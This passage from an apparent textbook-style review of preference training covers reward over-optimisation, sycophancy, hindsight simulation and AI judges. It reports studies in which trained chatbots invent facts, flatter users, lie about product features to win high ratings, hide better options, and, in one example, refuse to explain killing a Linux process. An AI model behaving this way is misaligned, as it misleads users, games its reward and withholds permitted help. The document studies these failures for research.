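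PPO can reinforce rare flaws even though it only approximates the exact solution by learning from sampled answers. It may never sample a one-in-a-thousand answer to a particular prompt, but the same flaw often shows up across many prompts. If the starting model invents a study in one answer per thousand, a single pass over 31,000 prompts would produce about 31 invented studies, and each high score would make such inventions a little more common.

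### Why low average error is not enough

Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, that a reward model with low error on its training distribution can still produce a policy with high regret. Regret is the true reward lost by using this policy instead of the best available one. The reasoning is the same as in the example. A reward model's error is an average over the data, so even a badly misjudged answer adds little to it if that answer is rare in the data, but the trained policy can still give that answer all the time.

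The theorem describes a worst case. This case requires that some bad answers are rare in the data, that the reward model's errors fall on those answers, and that training is free to move the policy toward them. If every answer were common enough in the data, a sufficiently low average error would rule out high regret. That condition is unrealistic for language models, which can produce far more answers than any dataset could cover.

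Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give an upper limit on the damage:

average reward error in use ≤ C × root-mean-square error on the training data

Here C is a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often prompts and answers occur in use than in the training data. It is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio of each prompt-answer pair's probability in use to its probability in the training data. In the example, the reward model is off by 4 points on one answer in a thousand, so its root-mean-square error is 0.126. C is about 30, so the limit is 3.83. This equals the gap between the average learned reward after training (1.91) and the average true reward (−1.91), so the inequality can't be improved in general.

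Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two coefficients, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in answers, which correspond to the two failures. If medical questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts and 20% of the prompts in use, the prompt coefficient is about 2.2. With an answer coefficient of 30, the error in use could then be up to 65 times the error in training. If people send prompts of a kind that never occurs in the labelled data, the prompt coefficient is infinite and the inequality sets no limit on the error in use.

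A developer can't simply calculate this limit before release, because the error term compares the learned reward with the true one, which preference labels don't reveal directly. The limit can also be much too pessimistic. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that an error shared by every answer to a prompt is harmless, because it doesn't affect the choice between them, and they bound regret using only the error left after removing this shared part. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much harm over-optimisation does in practice.

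### Measuring over-optimisation

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to rate answers at every stage of every training run would have cost too much, so the study replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

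They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

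where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. In the first formula the gold score peaks at d = a / 2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers had chosen this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more labels reduced the damage, but labels barely helped when there were fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score at any distance from the starting model was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty didn't lead the policy to better answers. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

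The main limitation of Gao and colleagues' experiment is that the "true" reward was a model. The experiment measures how far a reward model departs from the labels it was fitted to. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between those labels and what people want, so real over-optimisation could be worse than their curves indicate.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

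Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the largest achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL distance. Moving the policy further helps only until K reaches about log M, so a developer with more labels can afford to move it further, though not by much. Under this formula, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take a trillion comparisons.

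To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 comparisons, then fitted reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to these labels. The predicted dependence on M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, and about 95% to 96% when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is very slow. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model as the true reward. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy. Their theory also assumes a reward model that makes the best possible use of its labels, so it is more informative about how much good the labels can support than about how much harm a badly wrong reward model can do.

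A developer who could measure true reward would stop training when it peaked. In practice, the available measurements can disagree, a problem Lambert and Calandra (2023) call objective mismatch in *The Alignment Ceiling*. Developers fit the reward model to predict comparisons, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and evaluate the result with a third measure, such as a benchmark or an AI judge. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next, and none of the three directly measures whether the model serves its users. In one of their examples, Meta's chatbot Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a program. Lambert cautions against blaming such refusals on the training method alone, since they also reflected the developers' guidelines for collecting data and the instructions given to the released model.

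### What fresh labels repair

The obvious remedy is to collect labels on the answers the policy gives now. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested this on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They compared gathering labels throughout training with gathering them all at the beginning. The robots learned from 700 labels and the game-playing programs from 5,500. In these comparisons, a program produced the labels from the task's real score, so rater error did not affect the results.

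Training on early labels alone worked poorly. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. The early labels had captured only part of the objective, and the player optimised that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that developers need to collect feedback during training instead of all at once. The result fits the theory well, although it comes from small programs playing games.

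Gao and colleagues estimate how much repeated labelling would improve a language model. If the developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds and fits a new reward model before each one, the final true reward rises by b × d × log k under their formula for reinforcement learning. Going from one round to ten therefore helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. They did not test the calculation's assumption that a and b stay the same in every round.

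Fresh labels work well in the example of the flawed answer. After training, 96% of the policy's answers to that prompt are flawed, so a rater who sees one or two answers will almost certainly notice the problem. Now suppose there are two flawed answers, each with a starting probability of 0.001, and the reward model scores one at 2 and the other at 1.5. With β = 0.2, training raises their shares to 89% and 7%. The developer collects a few labels, finds the more common flaw, corrects its reward and trains again from the same starting model. The other flawed answer's share then rises to 64%. Each round of correction can make another error common enough to notice, and each requires new labels and another training run.

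In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) try to find errors in a learned reward before training a model on it. Their method, envelope sampling, labels answers that could become common under some plausible correction of the reward, with extra weight on those that would otherwise be rare. They compared it with labelling typical answers from the starting model.

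In one experiment, a language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical consultations, and an AI judge rewarded it for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. The researchers revised the judge's criteria using eight labelled notes and trained the model against the revised judge. With eight typical notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. With eight notes chosen by envelope sampling, it fell to 1.0%. The standard of truth was another AI model, not a physician, but the comparison shows that the choice of which answers to label matters a great deal.

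In the second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief. At the start, it gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues had set up the judge to reward agreement with the user, and optimising against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. After 256 labels on typical answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because almost all the labelled answers were correct. After 256 labels on answers chosen by envelope sampling, it was 2.1%. As in the example above, they calculated the optimised policy exactly, and they allowed only two answers to each question.

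### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

That trivia experiment deliberately rewarded sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or of that person's interests. Ordinary preference training may also reward it, since people like to hear that they are right. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too sycophantic, and in the PRISM-X experiment, preference training raised sycophancy. But a sycophantic model could also have learned the behaviour in pretraining or when it was trained to imitate written answers.

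*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families, some only pretrained and others also given imitation training, preference training or both. It measured how strongly each model favoured its own answers to multiple-choice questions and how far a user's claim shifted that preference. A model changes its answer only if the shift is larger than the answer's initial lead. For example, a claim that shifts the log-odds by 2 overturns an answer that leads by 1, but not one that leads by 5. Counting changed answers can therefore miss a user's influence on a model that strongly favours its initial answer.

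The study found two behaviours with different origins. One, a form of sycophancy, is inherited from pretraining, at least in outline. When a wrong claim came before the question, it already had some influence on every pretrained model, and more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Later training mostly preserved this order. In 196 of 200 checks of whether one kind of claim had more influence than another, the result was the same for the pretrained and released versions.

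Giving up a correct answer when a user objects is different because the behaviour can appear before preference training. In tests, a model answered correctly and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held with low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held with the most confidence. The behaviour had already appeared after imitation training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

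Preference training is therefore not needed to make models cave in, and its effect seems to depend on the data and the method. Preference training might still be an indirect cause if the answers used for imitation came from models that had gone through it. Yao and colleagues can't say which factor was responsible. They also cite Blank and colleagues (2026), who instead found that caving in grew mainly during preference training. Yao and colleagues' main tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so current models that reason before they answer may behave differently.

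If preference training increases sycophancy, the preference labels should favour answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked this in three public datasets, using an AI judge to rate how much each answer agreed with the user. The judge matched the majority verdict of human raters on 92% of test cases.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equal | Preferred answer agrees less |
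|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters, from Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers comparing chatbots) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is harmless because they often preferred agreement when the user was right. The datasets differ more on claims that should be challenged. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, raters in Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, while raters in Community Alignment chose it 2.3 points less often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that raters generally reward flattery.

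That conclusion is reasonable as a description of the labels, but with a small β, even a weak preference in the labels can become a strong one in the policy. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer wins 59% of the time when ties are excluded. If two equally likely answers differed only in how much they agreed with the user, a model trained on these labels with β = 0.1 would choose the more agreeable one 97% of the time. The same calculation gives 73% for Community Alignment. Real answers differ in many other ways, so the 97% and 73% figures are only illustrative, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the datasets.

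The same study also found causes of inappropriate agreement outside human preference data. When the researchers trained a small model with an AI judge whose criteria stressed values such as supportiveness, it agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria stressed the opposite values. They had picked values that seemed likely to produce this effect, but values picked at random had no consistent effect. Adding a short profile of the user before the question, after training, led to a larger increase. Across 14 models, it raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown.

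The evidence suggests that models inherit a tendency to defer to claims, that later training teaches many of them to back down when challenged, and that preference training can strengthen or weaken that habit depending on what its labels reward.

New labels on the policy's current answers help with sycophancy only if raters can recognise it and mark it down. They will correct a reward model that overrates agreement raters dislike, but if raters prefer to hear that they are right, more labels will only make the reward model match that preference more accurately. The same problem arises when answers win good ratings by misleading the rater, which is a form of feedback gaming. Labels on answers written without a user profile also can't show how the model behaves once it has one, so a developer who adds profiles to a released product would need ratings of answers written with those profiles.

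## Judging an answer before and after its consequences

New labels can't correct a mistake that raters make every time, and judging too early is a common cause of such mistakes. Raters usually judge advice before anyone has followed it, as do users who click a thumbs-up button at the end of a conversation. Both have to guess how the advice will turn out, and their main source of information may be the answer they are judging.

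Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the judge evaluates an answer after seeing its consequences or a simulation of them.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture format, and asks a shop's chatbot which of three models has it. None of them does. They score the outcome 0 if a customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys something that lacks the required feature. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable television scores 1 and one at twice that price scores 0.5.

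The score is a simple case of what Liang and colleagues call utility, which is the total benefit a person gets from what happens after the conversation:

utility = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + … + γᴺ × r_N

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the benefits at each step after the conversation, N is the number of steps, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later benefits count for less.

The foresight value of an answer is the utility a person expects after reading it, based on their beliefs about the world. The hindsight value is the utility that actually follows. The consequences have not happened yet at training time, so Liang and colleagues estimate hindsight value with a world model, which predicts what would happen next. They average the utility over the outcomes that are likely under the model.

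| The chatbot's answer | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and C have 8K (false) | Buys A, the cheaper of the two | 1 | −1 |
| None of the models has 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

The answer affects what the customer buys in both columns. The columns differ in whose information decides how good the purchase is.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge who goes by foresight value prefers the false answer 73% of the time, because it leads by 1 point, and a judge who goes by hindsight value prefers the true answer equally often. Suppose the chatbot starts out giving the false answer 5% of the time, and the KL penalty weight β is 0.2. Training on foresight raises the share of false answers to 89%, while training on hindsight lowers it to about 0.04%.

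### Why early ratings can reward false hope

Liang and colleagues argue that training on foresight encourages a model to raise people's expectations instead of improving their results. They start from the claim that the value of advice depends on what happens when someone acts on it. This is clearly true of shopping advice and less so of a poem or a joke, which people can enjoy immediately. People do act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

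The argument also requires that someone who rates advice before seeing its consequences is rating a prediction. This is true when the advice concerns something the rater can't see, such as the resolution of a television still in its box. It isn't true in general, because a rater can spot bad arithmetic or look up a doubtful claim.

An answer can change the prediction without changing the result. For example, telling the customer that model A has 8K resolution can change what they expect from its screen, but it doesn't change the screen. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports some related evidence from a human study of how people judge AI agents. People's beliefs about an agent's abilities affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs.

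Since training makes highly rated answers more common, it will produce more false optimism wherever false optimism raises ratings. Whether it does depends on how often raters catch it. Suppose raters who notice the false claim about model A value it at −1, and raters who don't notice value it at 1. The lie then wins most comparisons with the honest answer only if raters miss it more than half the time. So the argument shows that preference training will make models dishonest when raters miss lies often enough, not that it always will. Raters are most likely to miss lies that often where users know least.

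The proposed remedy is to have a world model, instead of the person, predict the outcome. Its inputs are the facts of the case and the customer's decision, but not the conversation. The chatbot's claim can then affect the predicted outcome only through what the customer buys, and a lie that leads to a bad purchase gets a bad rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the world model makes mistakes, because nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change those mistakes.

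The separation is incomplete because the judge reads the conversation as well as the outcome. A charming answer could therefore get a better rating than a blunt one that led to the same purchase.

### How hindsight simulation works

Each training label in the shopping experiment took several steps to produce:

1. The researchers set up a scenario with a type of product, three options and a customer who requires a certain feature. A table lists each option's price and eight features, some of them marked "not specified".
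2. The chatbot, which can see the table, talks to a simulated customer, who can't.
3. The simulated customer reasons about the conversation and chooses one of the options or nothing.
4. The world model supplies the result. With "partial hindsight", the customer learns only about the chosen option. With "oracle hindsight", the customer gets the full information.
5. An AI judge, acting as the customer, compares this visit with a visit to another shop's chatbot and picks the better service. The choice becomes a preference label.

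The researchers then trained the chatbot on these labels, either with a reward model and PPO or with DPO. For comparison, they trained other chatbots on immediate feedback, in which the judge compares the two conversations without knowing the result. Liang and colleagues call training on immediate feedback "RLHF", although an AI judge gave the labels in both cases.

Two other tasks, recommending restaurants and advising students on courses, followed the same pattern. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models far weaker than current ones. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both judge and world model in the main experiments. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons, 1,000 validation comparisons and 1,200 test scenarios.

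### What the experiments found

Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility in all three tasks. The clearest case was Llama-2-7B trained with PPO for shopping. Its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its average utility fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase can score below 0, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that did not meet their requirement, and most of them gave the chatbot five out of five.

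With partial hindsight, the same model achieved a utility of 0.18 and its ratings stayed high. In the 8K case, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of the televisions had the required resolution, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. With immediate feedback, PPO also led to lower utility than DPO. This fits the previous section's account of over-optimisation, though the experiment didn't test what caused the difference.

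These results come from conditions that favour hindsight. The simulated customer had no way to check the chatbot's claims, so immediate feedback was about as uninformed as it could be. The consequence of a purchase was also easy to predict, because it depended mostly on whether the product had one feature. A judge with access to the table could have detected the lie without any simulation. The experiment therefore supports the claim about incentives much more strongly than the claim that a model can forecast what happens after a career change. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events would need more adaptive simulation.

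Training on shopping alone also affected answers to unrelated questions. On TrustLLM, a set of tests for reliability, Llama-3-8B's average score for avoiding invented information rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with hindsight and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. Its sycophancy score, where lower is better, changed little, from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight and to 0.700 with immediate feedback.

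#### The test with people

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, with 200 people in the United States. Each person received one shopping scenario and a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about the feature and the price. After deciding whether to buy, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted returns as regret.

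| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these two chatbots by asking customers for a rating at the end of the chat would have found almost no difference. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings had no significant correlation with utility, so the company couldn't even have used them to identify the customers that chatbot had served badly.

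Participants shopped with imaginary money for a feature the researchers had chosen, and the study took about five minutes. It shows that people revise their ratings when they learn they were misled about a fact, but not how they would feel after living with a purchase for a year.

Another check tested whether the AI judge was a fair substitute for people. For each of ten scenarios, 30 participants visited two shops' chatbots and chose the one they preferred. The AI judge agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, though, a judge that agreed with the majority three times in four would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score. Comparing the judge with the majority also hides how much the 30 participants disagreed.

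### What happens to ratings in real use

There is less evidence about people who follow a chatbot's advice in their own lives. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed eight people for two weeks of ordinary chatbot use. A browser extension asked them to rate a conversation soon after it ended. It asked again when they received an email that seemed to be about the same thing, on average 44 hours later.

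Trust changed in 40 of the 71 conversations with both ratings, and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force. Another participant, by contrast, rated an answer as more accurate after reading several papers on the subject.

The study is too small to show that trust generally falls. Trust was the only one of five measures with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and five independent tests have about a 23% chance of producing at least one such result by luck. About 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, and an email on the same topic doesn't prove that anyone acted on the answer.

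#### A study of 1.5 million conversations

A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for harm in conversations with Claude. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Values here means lasting principles rather than passing preferences.

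A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the study mainly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation could lead to one of these results. It has three forms. Reality distortion potential arises when the chatbot could mislead someone about the facts, for example by confirming a delusion. Value judgement distortion potential arises when people leave moral judgements to the chatbot. Action distortion potential arises when they leave it decisions or actions that involve their values.

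The sample contained 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out those with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential harm in the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Opus also looked for signs that the harm had become real, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". More than 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

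| Form | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software. The counts of actual distortion are probably too low, because a user who regretted sending a message but never told Claude about it wouldn't appear in them.

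In the most common pattern of reality distortion, a user asked the AI to confirm a belief, the AI did, and the user built on it. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough, since many users handed over their judgement voluntarily.

#### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential in each of the three forms.

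The pattern changed when users seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. The share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below the baseline in conversations with signs of actual action distortion or value judgement distortion. But users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations more favourably than average, and some of them had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of those beliefs.

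The fall in ratings looks like the one in Liang and colleagues' human study, but it is weaker evidence because of how the classifier worked. To detect action distortion, the classifier was instructed to look for users who connected a regretted action to Claude's influence. People who have just expressed regret about following advice will tend to give it a thumbs-down. Those who were pleased with the result wouldn't count as cases of distortion, so the data don't show how people who followed Claude's advice rated it on average. The high ratings from users with false beliefs have a similar explanation, because one sign of a false belief was a grateful remark such as "you've opened my eyes".

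The higher ratings for potentially disempowering conversations don't have this problem, but users who choose to rate a conversation may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, if people disliked these conversations while they were happening, it would be surprising for all three forms to be rated above the baseline. A developer who trained directly on these ratings could easily reinforce this kind of conversation.

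#### Whether a trained preference model has the same bias

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to elicit one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the preference model to select the best reply from increasingly large groups of them.

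Choosing in this way didn't much change the share of disempowering replies. The preference model was therefore less biased than the raw thumbs-up data would suggest, but it didn't correct the problem. The prompts were artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in normal use.

Some replies that the study counted as disempowering were arguably not bad. In one example, a tired user who has skipped lunch and has a report due asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but hands the decision back at the end. The preference model scored the direct reply at 0.84 and the other at −0.14, and the study counted the direct reply as disempowering. Many people in that position would prefer the direct reply, and would probably still prefer it after they had eaten.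 Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader was noisy and sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently only because one included a phrase such as "you know best".

### Where hindsight can also mislead

#### The person never finds out

Users who never discover that they believe something false are the hardest case for hindsight feedback, because waiting doesn't make their feedback more accurate. For example, a person who takes a useless remedy for a cold will usually recover anyway and may recommend it to others.

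Liang and colleagues found a version of this problem in their own results. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said only option A met the requirement. The customer bought it, scored 770 / 950 = 0.81, and had no reason to complain, because partial hindsight revealed nothing about option B. Training had discouraged the chatbot from lying about the product the customer bought, but not from hiding a better one.

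With oracle hindsight, the judge would have learned about the cheaper dishwasher. Simulation has an advantage over real experience here, since it can show the judge facts that the customer would never have learned. But somebody has to know those facts. The researchers could look up a dishwasher's features in a table they had written themselves, but nobody has a comparable record of whether a user's partner is being manipulative.

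#### A good decision turns out badly

Consider a traveller who asks a chatbot whether to book a flight with a short connection or a long one. Suppose the short connection works nine times out of ten and is then worth 1 point more than the long one, because the traveller gets home earlier. If it fails, the traveller spends the night at the airport, which is 20 points worse. On average, the short connection is worth 1.1 points less:

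0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

The long connection is the better advice, but a judge who compares the outcomes of two travellers, one who took each connection, will prefer the short one 90% of the time. A reward model fitted to such labels would score the worse advice 2.2 points higher. Judging in hindsight removes the error caused by the chatbot's own claims but adds error caused by luck.

The definition of hindsight value avoids this error because it averages over possible outcomes. The error comes from turning single outcomes into comparisons, which show which trip went better but not by how much. A developer can reduce it by showing the judge many simulated trips for each piece of advice, including trips with missed connections. Real travellers can't provide this because each takes the trip only once, and those who were lucky may sincerely report that the advice was good.

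#### The world model makes the same mistakes

Suppose a chatbot and its world model have both learned from their training texts the false claim that a herbal supplement cures insomnia. The chatbot recommends it, the simulated customer buys it, the world model predicts better sleep, and the judge approves. As Liang and colleagues argue, the chatbot has no incentive to exaggerate, but the judge's label is still wrong.

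Optimisation can make such errors more harmful. What the policy tells the customer can't change the world model's mistakes, but training can still teach the policy to recommend whatever the world model overrates. This is over-optimisation again, with the world model as part of the reward. A bad recommendation that is rare at first could end up in most of the trained chatbot's answers, as with the flawed answer in the previous section.

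Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as world models become more capable. That is reasonable for errors about well-studied subjects, such as whether a supplement works, but a more capable model still can't determine how a particular customer slept unless somebody provides that information. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) found that a better judge was not enough to supervise AI agents working towards open-ended real-world goals, and concluded that in some domains the limiting factor is the information the judge receives.

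Also, for some requests, the world model can't be independent of the answer. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written. To predict how the recipient would react, a world model would have to take the message as input, and the message is the policy's own output. Training could then favour messages that work on a simulated partner, whether or not they would work on the real one.

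#### When to ask

Even an accurate prediction does not settle how long to wait before asking for a judgement. A person who leaves a relationship on a chatbot's advice may regret it after a week and be glad after a year. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers who train for long-term results must state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and by which values.

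Liang and colleagues have a theorem about the length of the wait, and it shows how much depends on this choice. If the benefit at each step lies between 0 and 1, then ignoring everything after step N can distort the comparison between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, total utility can't exceed 10. Stopping immediately, as ordinary preference training does, allows an error of up to 9. Looking 10 steps ahead reduces the limit to 3.1, and looking 50 steps ahead reduces it to 0.05. Moderate patience seems to be enough here only because γ = 0.9 assumes that benefits lose a tenth of their importance at every step. With γ = 0.99, total utility can reach 100, and a developer who looks 50 steps ahead could still be wrong by 60. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either value of γ, and the labels don't either, because they contain no judgements about what happens after the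 developer stops looking.

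## AI judges in place of human raters

The labels in Liang and colleagues' main experiments came from a language model, and developers now use such models widely to rate answers. An AI judge takes an answer with some context and returns a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, writes this as

verdict = J(x, C)

where x is the answer and C is whatever else the judge receives, such as the user's prompt, a rival answer or a list of criteria. The verdict may be a choice between two answers or a score for one. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), scores are more practical when there are many models to compare, but they can miss small differences and are likely to shift if the developer changes the judge model.

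A judge can apply a written standard, predict what an average rater would say, or check facts that a rater would miss. In the café example, the woman preferred the flattering review of her weak plan. A judge with a rule against flattery should choose the critical review. A judge that predicts raters should choose whichever review most raters would, even if the praise fools them. A judge that checks facts should compare the expected number of customers with the number of seats. Judges are usually measured by how often they agree with human raters, which suits only those meant to predict raters, because a judge that correctly catches a mistake most raters overlook gets a lower score.

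### How AI feedback enters training

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used an AI judge to apply a written standard. They wanted to make a chatbot harmless without human labels about harm. They started with one trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They had it criticise each answer against a written principle and then rewrite it, repeating this several times with randomly drawn principles. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers.

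In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge chose between them using one of 16 principles, such as preferring what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The researchers combined 182,831 of these AI labels for harmlessness with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, trained one reward model on both, and used it to train the chatbot in the usual way.

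Crowdworkers found the chatbot trained with an AI judge less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than chatbots trained on human labels alone. But the comparison was not quite even, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question. The human training labels were collected before that instruction was introduced, when raters often rewarded dodging. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions rather than a better judge. That still favours the method, since rewriting a sentence in an AI judge's instructions costs far less than collecting tens of thousands of new human labels. People also still supplied the values. Bai and colleagues picked the principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a larger group should redevelop them.

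In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one small model on human labels and another on labels from a larger model, then asked people to evaluate both.

| What people judged | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

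The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The judge matched human choices between summaries 78% of the time, while pairs of people agreed an estimated 73% to 77% of the time. This comparison favors the judge because it was tested only on pairs where the human rater had been confident.

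The judge agreed with the human labels on only about 72% of the harmlessness comparisons, yet people found the model trained on the judge's labels more harmless than the one trained on the human labels. This suggests that many of the judge's disagreements with the raters weren't mistakes.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used AI judges to predict human raters' choices, so that researchers could test training methods cheaply before paying people for feedback. Their 13 simulated raters, made by giving different prompts to several OpenAI models, agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. The simulated raters ranked methods and models in nearly the same order as human feedback did, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings.

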